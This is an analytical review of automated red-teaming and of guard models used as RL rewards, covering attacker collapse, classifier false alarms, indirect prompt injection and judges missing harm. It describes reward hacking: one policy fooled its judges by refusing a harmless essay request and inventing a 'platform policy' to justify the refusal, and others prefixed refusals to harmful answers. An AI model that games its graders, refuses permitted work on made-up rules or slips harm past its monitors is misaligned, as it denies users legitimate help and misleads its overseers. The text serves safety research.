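The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests why such a small change mattered. It multiplies a question's original frequency by exp(reward/beta) and then rescales. For a question whose replies always score 0.99, that factor is 1,000 at the strongest of the three penalties and about 46,000 at the weakest. Gopher had already written versions of the question before reinforcement learning, so the attacker didn't have to invent it. Lyu and colleagues likewise found, in an experiment with mathematics judges, that training first amplified patterns the policy already produced.

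This is mode collapse, but it isn't necessarily gaming. The chatbot did say in some replies that invisibility would be useful for spying on people. A developer might well want to know that, though people could disagree about whether such a reply is offensive. We can't use the 42.3% figure to decide whether it is, because the figure comes from the classifier that supplied the reward.

The classifier might also have reacted to the questions, since the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 2.3% without training to between 13.5% and 19.5% with reinforcement learning. That can't be the whole explanation. Among inoffensive questions alone, the share of replies rated offensive was about 3% without training and about 10% at an α of 0.4. (The paper gives the second breakdown for an α of 0.3, but its percentages add up only for 0.4.)

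Perez and colleagues recognised that a flawed classifier could raise many false alarms, and advised using it in that case only to collect candidates for other classifiers or people to check. To reduce missed harm, they suggested lowering the threshold for calling a text harmful. That would flag more candidates among the prompts an attacker has already written, but it wouldn't change what the attacker learns from a reward like theirs, which depends on the probability the classifier assigns, not the threshold.

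### Nonsense rated as false

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* to starting red-teaming from an existing classifier. They argue that if a classifier can already recognise a failure, developers could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, so red-teaming adds little. The objection is too strong for ordinary use, because a filter hides a weakness without explaining it and blocks some harmless text. But it is fair when an attacker produces mainly false alarms, because developers then learn about the classifier and nothing about the target model.

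Their alternative is to sample the target's ordinary outputs, label them, train a classifier on those labels, and only then train an attacker. In a first experiment, the target was GPT-2 XL, and an existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human labeller. The attacker, GPT-2 large, was trained with PPO, using five classifiers trained on those labels as the reward. A second reward term rewarded variety within each batch of prompts, measured by how far apart the prompts were in the target's internal representation. The stand-in labeller rated less than 1% of the target's unprompted sentences as toxic, compared with 31% of its completions to the trained attacker's prompts.

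Without the variety term, the attacker wrote prompts that consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions counted as toxic. In Gopher's collapse, by contrast, the repeated question drew replies that scored as offensive. The paper doesn't give the reward these prompts earned, so the attacker may have found a flaw in the five classifiers that the stand-in labeller didn't share, or it may have drifted into repetition without learning anything useful.

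The second experiment is a clearer case of exploiting false alarms. Casper and colleagues tried to make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods, and compared three sets of reward classifiers. They trained the first set on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 factual claims labelled true or false. They trained the second on CommonClaim, a new dataset of 20,000 sentences written by that model, which people had labelled as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The third set used the same sentences and the same three labels, but ChatGPT assigned the labels.

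| Source of labels | Ordinary outputs rated false | Completions rated false after training | What the attacker drew from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Abusive and violent fragments |
| CommonClaim, human labels | 30% | 74% | Fragments about American politics |
| CommonClaim, ChatGPT labels | 17% | 76% | Abuse, and strings resembling computer code |

With the CREAK classifiers, the attacker's success rate was almost perfect, but the completions did not tend to be untrue. Most made no checkable claim. The classifiers had learned only from true and false claims, so they had to label even an incoherent insult as one or the other. Before the attacker's training began, they already rated 61% of the target's ordinary statements false, while the human labellers rated 22% false.

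Casper and colleagues conclude that the third label made the classifier harder to game. The ChatGPT run casts doubt on this, because its classifiers also had a "neither" label and were trained on the target's own sentences, but the attacker still gamed them with nonsense. These classifiers reproduced ChatGPT's labels better than the human-label classifiers reproduced human labels, getting 63% of "false" sentences and 58% of "neither" sentences right, compared with 44% and 19%. The researchers infer that human labels were key. ChatGPT's labels agreed with the human ones on 54% of sentences, while the two people who labelled each sentence agreed with each other only 60.5% of the time.

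It is also unclear how well the human-label version worked. The researchers say its completions appear to include topics associated with misinformation. They take this as a sign that the classifiers generalised, since the training data contained hardly any political statements. It is equally plausible that the classifiers mistakenly scored political fragments as false because they were unfamiliar. Many of the printed completions break off or run several headlines together, and the human labellers were told to mark ungrammatical text as "neither". By that standard, several of the listed successes are false alarms too. Counting how often people judged the completions false would have settled this, but the researchers relied on reading samples.

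Removing the variety term caused collapse here as well, with 61 of 100 sampled prompts exactly the same.

### Refusals scored as hate speech

The clearest false alarms come from an experiment in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, where a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier rewarded prompts that Llama 2 answered harmlessly. The paper prints four of these exchanges. In each, the attacker asked for something hateful or violent and Llama 2 refused, but the hate-speech classifier gave a high score, between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard scored the same exchanges between 0.00 and 0.02.

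The researchers call this reward hacking but don't investigate what triggered the high scores. Three of the four prompts asked for ways to hurt members of groups that don't seem to exist, and the refusals repeated the request, stating that the model couldn't give advice on harming or killing the group. This wording suggests that the classifier may have given the refusals high scores because it relies heavily on violent words close to a group's name. The same weakness leads toxicity classifiers to penalise harmless sentences containing identity terms.

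The prompt may also have raised the score directly, because the classifier received it along with the reply. Researchers could separate the prompt's effect from the refusal's by scoring each refusal on its own, then scoring the hateful prompt with a bland reply. If the prompt alone is enough, the attacker can earn its reward by writing hateful text, whatever the target replies. It can do this easily after fine-tuning on 3,003 toxic prompts.

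Four chosen examples aren't enough to establish how often this happened, but the paper reports the same problem with two other training methods when the targets were Llama 2 and Gemma, which both had safety training. The researchers kept the hate-speech classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly, which had little or no safety training. One would expect this difference between weak and well-defended targets.

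For the safety-trained targets, they switched to Llama Guard, both as the reward and as the judge of success. This fixed the problem with refusals, since Llama Guard recognised them. However, any harmless responses it wrongly flagged would now count as successful attacks in the results.

One of those results shows that an attacker can collapse without exploiting false alarms triggered by the prompt alone. An attacker trained on Gemma with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, ended up writing almost identical prompts, and 98% of them succeeded against Gemma. When tested on ten other models, the same prompts succeeded 91% of the time against one, a Mistral model, and never against the other nine. If the prompt alone had triggered Llama Guard, the rate would have been high for every model, so the score must have depended on what Gemma and Mistral replied. The attacker trained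 with the hate-speech classifier exploited false alarms without collapsing, writing several different prompts that all drew refusals.

Fixing one failure therefore may not help with the other. An attacker that varies its attacks more can produce many different false positives instead of one, and an attacker trained against a better classifier can still repeat a single attack that really works.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

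The paper's own remedy is aimed at collapse. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to put most of an attacker's probability on whatever scores highest. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so that a prompt with half the reward should appear half as often. For a prompt x, the researchers defined that reward as

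R(x) = π₀(x) × t(x)^(1/β)

where π₀(x) is the prompt's probability under the attacker before this training and t(x) is the toxicity score, averaged on a log scale over five sampled replies. (The paper can also adjust the weight of the first factor, but used the value that leaves it unchanged.) The first factor favours natural-sounding prompts. The second makes high-scoring prompts more common, with β controlling how strongly.

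This is the same distribution as the optimum under a KL penalty, with log t(x) as the reward. The novelty lies in the training procedure. For each sampled prompt, the method minimises

( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

where Z is a single number that it learns along the way. The loss is zero for every prompt only when π(x) equals R(x)/Z. If one prompt takes over, its probability is far above that value and the loss pushes it back down, even though the prompt earns a high reward. The method also learns from stored prompts and from prompts sampled at higher temperatures, so good finds don't vanish when the attacker stops writing them.

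Proportional sampling can still be very uneven. The main runs used a β of 0.1, which raises the toxicity score to the tenth power, so a prompt scoring 0.90 is about 1,000 times as likely to be sampled as an equally natural one scoring 0.45. The researchers had trouble choosing β because the GFlowNet lost much of its variety at some settings and succeeded less often at others. They warn that a very small β would draw it towards odd prompts that only the classifier scores as toxic.

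They therefore added a second stage, which starts from the attacker as it was before GFlowNet training and fine-tunes it on the collected prompts that scored above 0.7 for toxicity and read naturally enough. Each of these prompts counts equally, whether it scored 0.75 or 0.99. This stage took about two hours, compared with nearly two days for the first.

On Gemma, 11.6% of the prompts succeeded with the GFlowNet alone, and 85.2% succeeded when the second stage was added. The same prompts worked on the ten other models at rates from 22.9% to 77.2%. An attacker trained on Llama 2 succeeded with 65% of its prompts against GPT-4o, which it had never been trained on. Prompts that work across models are useful to developers because they point to weaknesses that several models share.

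It doesn't rule out false alarms, which could carry over just as well. A prompt that triggers Llama Guard regardless of the reply would count as a success against every model, so such prompts can't make up more than about 23% of the total, the lowest success rate among the ten models. This rough limit doesn't cover false alarms that depend on how a model phrases its answer.

The method has no safeguard against a bad classifier. The hate-speech classifier gave one of the four refusals a score of 0.90, which gives it about 35% of the maximum weight at a β of 0.1. With Llama Guard's score of 0.01, the weight is practically zero. All four hate-speech scores were above 0.7, so prompts with average scores like these would also pass into the second stage. The choice of classifier made the difference, and the attacker that gamed the hate-speech classifier was itself a GFlowNet with the second stage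 added.

### Rewards for novelty

A more direct response to collapse is to reward the attacker for writing something new. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* gives it a bonus for varied word choices and a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. Difference is measured both by shared wording and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. The variety term of Casper and colleagues also rewards difference, but compares prompts only within a batch.

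Later comparisons have found mixed results. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* found that the novelty method produced effective but not very varied prompts for weak targets. Against Gemma and Llama 2, none of the method's prompts scored above 0.2 with Llama Guard. When successful prompts are extremely rare, an attacker can presumably earn more reward by writing novel prompts, which is easy, than by searching for successful ones.

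Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The novelty method raised diversity, by their measure, from 0.02 under plain reinforcement learning to 0.08, but the success rate fell from 96% to 69% and varied greatly between three runs. The novelty attacker's prompts still looked much alike to a human reader. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, who may have put less effort into tuning the novelty method, although Beutel and colleagues used the settings its developers recommended.

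Attackers can also game a novelty reward. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they penalised length. They also noticed attackers reusing one format, such as a request for a satirical article, for every subject. The embeddings differed because the subjects did, even though the tactic was the same.

They solved this by measuring only differences in style. They found the directions in the embedding space that distinguished the attack goals from each other, removed those directions from every prompt's embedding, and compared what remained. During training, the attacker made five attempts at each goal and received a higher reward when an attempt differed in style from its earlier ones. The adjustment raised the method's diversity of style from 0.38 to 0.48.

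A novelty reward doesn't affect whether the classifier is right when it flags text as harmful. It discourages the attacker from repeating a false alarm in the same words, but rewards it for finding new ones.

### A separate goal for each attack

Beutel and colleagues also gave the attacker a different goal each time, with its own test for success. In the usual set-up, one classifier decides whether any answer is toxic, so the attacker can keep repeating one prompt that works. They took thousands of harmful requests from an existing dataset and had a language model turn each into an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the answer. For a request about embezzlement, the criterion was that the answer explains in detail how to embezzle money. A language model then judged whether the target's answer met the criterion, and its probability of "yes" became part of the reward.

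A test like this should resist the false alarms that refusals caused, because a refusal to explain embezzlement contains the word "embezzle" but no explanation.

The full reward multiplied several parts:

success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The success score averaged the goal-specific judgment and the score from OpenAI's Moderation API. Similarity counted only for the first attempt at a goal, and difference only for later attempts. The table compares this method with simpler ones on 654 goals held out of training. Higher diversity means more varied prompts.

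| Training of the attacker | Success by Moderation API | Success at the assigned goal | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API reward only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| With novelty rewards | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| With goals, one attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| With goals, five attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| With goals, five attempts, style only | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

An attacker that only had to satisfy the Moderation API did so almost every time but never achieved the goal it was given. It used nearly the same prompt for every goal, which can't produce hundreds of different results even if the target's answer is harmful. The failures therefore don't show that 96% of the alarms were false. They do show that a high success rate against the API is weak evidence of how broad a target's weaknesses are.

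Even with goal-specific rewards, success at the assigned goal reached only 3% to 15%. Beutel and colleagues observed that the attackers often satisfied the Moderation API and largely ignored the goals. This strategy can earn more reward because the two scores are averaged. For example, a stock prompt that reliably gets 0.95 from the Moderation API and 0 for the goal would earn a success reward of 0.475. A prompt tailored to the goal might get 0.95 on both scores one time in five and 0 on both otherwise, for an average reward of 0.19, less than half as much.

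If the reward multiplied the two scores, the stock prompt would get a reward of zero and the tailored one about 0.18. The goal test would then act as a gate, because a high score elsewhere couldn't make up for failing it. But an attacker that rarely meets the goal would get almost no reward to learn from. Beutel and colleagues kept the other parts of the reward away from zero for this reason. They mention multiplication as an option for these two scores but didn't report trying it.

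The similarity term gradually reduces the attacker's reward as its prompt becomes less similar to an example written for the goal. The reduction follows an S-shaped curve centred on a similarity of 0.75, so an attack keeps 82% of its reward at a similarity of 0.9 but only 18% at 0.6. In tests with a single run per setting, this term increased diversity considerably, while the goal-specific judgment on its own produced an attacker much like one trained on the Moderation API alone.

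A gate on intent can't prevent all false alarms, because it checks that the attacker asked for the right thing but not that the target supplied it. If hateful content was the goal, the hateful prompts that Llama 2 refused would pass such a gate, and the classifier's mistake would still determine the reward unless the answer was also tested.

The goal-specific judgments helped more when they were the only measure of success. In a second task, indirect prompt injection, the attacker wrote instructions to be hidden in web pages or other outside text that a model reads while helping a user. No general classifier can score this, because the same reply may be right for one user and wrong for another. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, and diversity fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20 or 0.21. The same kind of judgment served as both reward and test, so the success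 rates may include some errors by the judge.

Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may find weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, which they call an open problem. They have only anecdotal evidence that narrower criteria help.

### Retraining the target

In all of these experiments the target stayed fixed while the attacker learned. Another way to prevent collapse is to retrain the target on the attacks found so far, then continue training the attacker. Once the target resists a prompt, that prompt should stop earning reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. Beutel and colleagues recommend alternating in this way with any red-teaming method, although they didn't test it. *Learning diverse attacks* took one such step by safety-tuning Gemma on each attacker's prompts, and varied prompts gave the broadest protection.

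The approach assumes that retraining the target removes the reward, which is true of real successes but not of false alarms. If the target already refuses a prompt and the classifier scores the refusal as toxic, teaching the target to refuse doesn't remove the reward. Suppose that 80 of every 100 rewarded prompts draw harmful responses and 20 are false alarms. After the target learns to refuse all 100, the 20 false alarms still earn a reward. The other 80 don't, unless the target's refusals repeat the hateful request and become false alarms too. An attacker trained further against this target therefore has a stronger incentive to exploit the classifier.

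Adaptive targets therefore need a check for refusals before each round of retraining. A simple check could catch the clearest cases, since all four refusals that scored as hate speech opened with the same sentence. Developers could use a separate classifier to detect refusals and set their reward to zero. They would still need to read a sample of the replies it flags, because a reply can begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer.

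## Do current guard models hold up as rewards?

*Learning diverse attacks* showed that Llama Guard recognised refusals that an older hate-speech classifier scored as toxic, but that result gives little evidence about the harm a guard model misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* tested this directly over 23 reinforcement learning runs, measuring how much harmful text a current safety judge passed with high confidence and whether that amount grew during training.

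Two of the runs used WildGuard as the reward classifier. The others relied at least partly on Jev, a commercial judge that TypeSafe announced in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Jev takes a prompt, a response and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The questions can be about anything, but these runs used it as a guard model.

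The policies were two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained them with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses to each prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool. The rest were general requests and harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. On a harmful prompt, the standard reward was

1 − p,

where p is Jev's probability that the response meaningfully helps to cause harm. On all other prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so a policy that refused everything would lose reward on more than half of the prompts.

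### The amount and the share of missed harm

Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The researchers set a confidence threshold of 0.93, the lowest at which Jev's confident verdicts were right at least 95% of the time on 100 labelled examples. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev labels safe with at least this confidence. The threshold matters because developers can save money by sending only uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, and then nobody checks the confident ones.

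The study tracked confident misses in two ways:

- amount = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts
- share = confident misses / harmful responses to harmful prompts

Calculating either requires knowing which responses are harmful. Two reference judges that had no influence on the reward, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, labeled the responses separately. For Qwen3Guard, "unsafe" counted as harmful and "controversial" counted as safe. The researchers then compared the first 50 training steps with the second half of training.

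In one of the main Llama runs, Qwen3Guard rated 10.3% of the early responses to harmful prompts as harmful, and 3.0% of the late ones. Confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses, but their share of the harmful responses rose from 14% to 18% because the other harmful responses fell faster.

### Guard models miss many of the same responses

Before any training, the researchers tested Jev on WildGuardTest, a set of model responses with human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all of its confident errors would reward harmful responses.

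Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did about as well as Jev. When the researchers set the thresholds so that each classifier sent the same proportion of responses to a stronger judge, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard 33. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed only about three or four of them. If a developer trained a policy against Jev and then tested it with Llama Guard 3, the test would probably overlook about half of the harmful responses that Jev confidently missed.

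Mistakes in the human labels may explain some of the overlap. If an annotator marked a harmless response as harmful, every accurate classifier would appear to miss it.

Models also share errors outside safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three fast, inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, whereas independent errors would have produced 50.3%. On most of the panels with graded ratings, Jev and the language models all rated the texts lower than the human raters did, so some of the shared errors may reflect a stricter standard.

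Adding more judges is therefore less useful than it seems. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error made by every judge changes their average score without making them disagree, so a developer can't detect it by looking for disagreement.

A software update didn't remove Jev's weakness either. The next version confidently missed 29 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, compared with 30 before. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 reduced the misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but a stronger judge would then have had to check 63% of all responses, so using Jev would save little.

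### Training on the judge's probability

The table shows confident misses in six Llama runs as a percentage of responses to harmful prompts. The HarmBench column shows the percentage of that benchmark's harmful requests that succeeded against the trained model, according to the benchmark's own classifier. The HarmBench figure was 28.7% before training. The WildGuard rows use WildGuard's confidence with a threshold of 0.99, so their levels aren't directly comparable with the others.

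| Reward | Run | Misses by Qwen3Guard, early → late | Misses by gpt-oss, early → late | HarmBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 4.0 |
| Jev's probability | 2 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 | 15.3 |
| Jev, cut to 0 or 1 | 1 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 | 16.3 |
| Jev, cut to 0 or 1 | 2 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 | 16.7 |
| WildGuard's probability | 1 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 | 4.0 |
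| WildGuard's probability | 2 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 | 6.3 |

Eleven runs across both policies used Jev's probability as the safety reward. Some also added a helpfulness reward or changed the strength of the optimisation. Confident misses decreased in all 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, with statistically significant decreases in seven, and in ten runs by gpt-oss's labels. But their share rose in nine runs by Qwen3Guard's labels.

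The fall fits the formula for the optimum, because a confident miss can receive a reward as low as 0.93, while a plain refusal presumably receives close to 1.

Each main condition had only two runs, and runs with the same reward could turn out very differently, so comparisons between rewards are less certain than they look in the table. Results also changed sharply within a run. In the second run with Jev's probability, the HarmBench rate rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. In another run, which used yes-or-no verdicts from gpt-4o-mini as the safety reward, it fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200.

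### Cutting the reward to 0 or 1

Two Llama runs showed escape when the only change was to the reward, which gave a response to a harmful prompt 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The share of confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points according to Qwen3Guard's labels. Both increases were significant, and gpt-oss's labels also showed a rise in both runs.

A developer who tested only on HarmBench would have missed the problem, because the success rate there fell from 28.7% for the untrained model to about 16.5% in both runs, a clear improvement. On StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful prompts with its own grader, both trained models scored slightly worse than the untrained one (0.021 and 0.022, compared with 0.018), but such a small difference would be easy to dismiss.

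As in the earlier invented example with a threshold, a confident miss now earns as much as a refusal, so the share of confident misses is bound to rise somewhat as training removes the harm that Jev catches. But this can't explain the whole increase. In the first run, about 14.7% of early responses were harmful but not confident misses. If training had removed all of these and left the other responses in the same proportions, confident misses would have risen from 2.4% to 2.8%, but they reached 3.9%.

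The reward for not refusing harmless prompts may explain the rest. A policy that learns to answer those prompts may also become more likely to answer harmful ones, and a 0-or-1 safety reward penalises this only when Jev detects the harm. The study didn't test this explanation.

The 0-or-1 reward also gave the policy much less to learn from. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward. On Llama, this happened in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was Jev's probability. Each training step contained about 13 harmful prompts, so on average the policy could learn about safety from only about one of them under the 0-or-1 reward, compared with three or four under the probability reward.

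In the groups that carried a signal early in training, the standard deviation of the rewards was about 0.41 with the 0-or-1 reward and 0.06 with the probability reward. The researchers describe the 0-or-1 signal as oversized, but their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should remove most of this difference. The scarcity of informative groups is probably the more serious problem, because it lets a single odd group determine what the policy learns about safety in a given step.

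A scarce reward signal doesn't produce escape on its own. When gpt-4o-mini supplied yes-or-no verdicts as the reward, 85% to 88% of the harmful-prompt groups carried no signal. Confident misses rose in both Llama runs with this reward and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of the four changes was significant. The researchers didn't try Jev's 0-or-1 reward on Qwen, so the escape they found may be specific to Llama.

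They also tested only the two extremes. A reward with three or five levels might behave more like the probability. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) used a three-level reward for an attacker model, which earned half a point when Qwen3Guard rated the target's answer "controversial". The paper warns that using this reward alone can lead to gaming, with answers that score highly but stray from the intended harm. The attacker was rewarded for eliciting harm, while safety training rewards a model for avoiding it, so how a multi-level reward would behave in safety training remains an open question.

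### Misses on health prompts

The rise in confident misses under the 0-or-1 reward came disproportionately from medical and mental-health prompts, where they rose by 5.2 percentage points in one Llama run and 6.7 in the other. On all other prompts they rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which wasn't significant.

Health is a plausible weak spot because harmful advice about a drug dose can look like ordinary medical information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that language models were less consistent, both with themselves and with each other, when judging advice in regulated fields such as finance than when judging explicit harm such as violence. The study had no human labels to show which verdicts were right.

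The health result is tentative. The researchers divided the prompts by subject only after the experiment, each early window contained fewer than 60 harmful health prompts, and gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on them.

### Refusing and then complying

WildGuard's results depend on which reference judge labels the responses. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the two WildGuard runs were the safest in the study. Harmful responses fell from 8.8% to 0.4% of responses to harmful prompts in one run and from 10.1% to 0.6% in the other, and the rate of confident misses barely changed. By gpt-oss's labels, the rate of confident misses rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

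Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Of 310 such responses from late in training, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 as unsafe.

WildGuard may have learned to treat an opening refusal as a sign of safety. Feng and colleagues found that every refusal of a harmful prompt in its training data is labeled "unharmful". Most of those responses probably contained only a refusal. Other kinds of judges also react to polite openings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which starting a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

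It is less clear why the policy went on to comply, since a refusal alone would have received the same reward. On harmful prompts, WildGuard rewarded responses that looked safe, and on harmless ones it rewarded responses that weren't refusals. The policy may have partly learned both behaviors, and so begun with an apology and then answered.

Nobody checked these responses by hand, so gpt-oss may have been too strict. StrongREJECT's grader gives gpt-oss's ratings some support, because it scored both WildGuard-trained models as more harmful than the original (0.046 and 0.031, against 0.018). HarmBench's classifier rated them as less harmful, with success rates of 4.0% and 6.3%, down from the original's 28.7%.

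This was hard to predict from WildGuard's accuracy before training. It had labelled 12.4% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest as safe with high confidence, hardly more than Jev. To test whether extra sentences could mislead Jev, the researchers had also added an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to the end of 801 harmful responses, which changed at most 1.7% of Jev's harmful verdicts. A comparable test for WildGuard would have to put a refusal at the beginning.

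### What the human annotators found

Two annotators read 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward and a stronger KL penalty. Sixty were responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of those 60 (13.3%), and for two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe (11.1%). Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated how often Jev confidently passed harmful responses by a factor of seven to nine.

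Based on Qwen3Guard's labels, confident misses made up just over 1% of late responses to harmful prompts in these two runs. The true figure seems to have been closer to 0.1%, judging by the human labels. The annotators also found two harmful responses among those that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labeled safe. After the researchers weighted the sample to match the full set of responses, such cases also came to about 0.1%. Harm that neither classifier detected may therefore have been as common as harm that only Qwen3Guard detected, although both estimates are based on a handful of cases.

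The two annotators often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they did, one designated annotator's label decided the result. If a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, 33.3% of the 60 responses would have counted as harmful instead of 13.3%.

The researchers gave stronger judges the ten confidently passed responses that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, and gpt-4o-mini caught none. This result is weakened by the fact that the two annotators hadn't agreed that any of the ten was harmful, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been reasonable opinions about borderline cases.

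Other audits have also found responses that are hard to label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and discussed every disagreement, but they still classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, Llama Guard matched the human label 102 times and GPT-4o 103 times. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so these agreement rates are lower than one would expect in ordinary use.

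*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more pessimistic. It compared four safety judges with human labels for 6,642 responses, most of them from attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards, and found that the judges' accuracy often fell to nearly that of random guessing. People labelled only responses that another classifier had flagged as harmful. This selection excludes the obvious refusals that judges get right, and it makes the study more informative about false alarms than about missed harm. The study is still relevant to *Jev-as-a-Reward*, which scored its models with one of the four judges, the HarmBench classifier. There, however, the classifier scored responses to plain requests without an added attack, which are probably easier to judge.

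The human audit also only partly answers the main question about Jev. It covered only the end of training, so it shows that little harm remained by the annotators' standard, but not whether the harm Jev missed had fallen. The conclusion that it fell still depends on the reference judges. If Qwen3Guard overstated confident misses by the same factor throughout training, the missed harm did fall. Human labels for a sample from the first 50 steps would test whether that factor stayed the same.

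### The cost in usefulness

Safety on HarmBench improved in every run that used Jev's probability, but the policies became less useful, so the researchers tried adding a helpfulness score from Jev to the reward for harmless prompts. The table gives percentages for the two main runs of each kind. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The last column shows how often gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's on general instructions.

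| Policy and reward | HarmBench success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7 | 28.7 | |
| Llama, probability | 4.0 and 15.3 | 25.6 and 15.7 | 22.7 and 34.1 |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7 and 3.3 | 42.8 and 22.9 | 59.4 and 53.2 |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0 | 17.9 | |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3 and 4.7 | 47.8 and 76.9 | 16.8 and 19.7 |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7 and 11.7 | 70.2 and 26.6 | 44.1 and 46.5 |

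The helpfulness score recovered most of the lost quality, and on Llama, gpt-oss rated the resulting answers better than the original model's. Length can't explain this gain, since the trained models' answers were shorter. Over-refusal remained a problem, particularly on Qwen, where every run with Jev's probability ended with more refusals of harmless requests than before training, even though the reward penalised those refusals.

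Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to gpt-4o-mini made over-refusal worse on Llama without clearly improving safety. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3%. In the human audit, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses about which Jev was uncertain, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. Those harmless responses received a reward of 0 instead of Jev's uncertain score, which may explain the increase in refusals.

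### Other judges under reinforcement learning

Recent experiments with other kinds of judges had worse results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied judges of general answer quality in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's scores, trained policies against these smaller judges with GRPO, and then scored the policies with gpt-oss.

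Some judges gave a score immediately, and every policy trained against one of these eventually gamed it, earning close to the maximum from the judge while its score from gpt-oss fell. Larger judges only delayed the gaming, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. The reward was the average of all the scores the judge considered possible, so it was graded, like Jev's probability. A graded reward therefore isn't enough to prevent gaming.

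Judges that reason before scoring can also be fooled. Policies trained against them scored very well with gpt-oss too, which suggested that the problem was solved, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to fool both judges. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused on the grounds of "platform policy", marked the end of its response, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. It then made up a platform rule that prohibited exactly this request. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy. Even after they rewrote gpt-oss's instructions to warn against it, gpt-oss gave these outputs high scores.

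The policy also did well on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 rated the policy's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

These results bear on the Jev study in two ways. First, gpt-oss was one of the study's two reference judges, so a good score from it is weaker evidence than it appears. The study's policies did have less opportunity to learn what fools gpt-oss, because none trained against it or a judge built to imitate it. Second, the policies' scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment rose sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, which suggests that they took that long to find the strategy. The Jev runs stopped at 300 steps, so longer training might uncover more weaknesses.

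Wang's mathematics judges also show that using a probability as the reward does not prevent gaming. Wang calibrated the probabilities on the policy's answers before training, yet every judge came to accept more wrong answers. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy on new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points, so for that policy the problem came from the judge rather than the training method.

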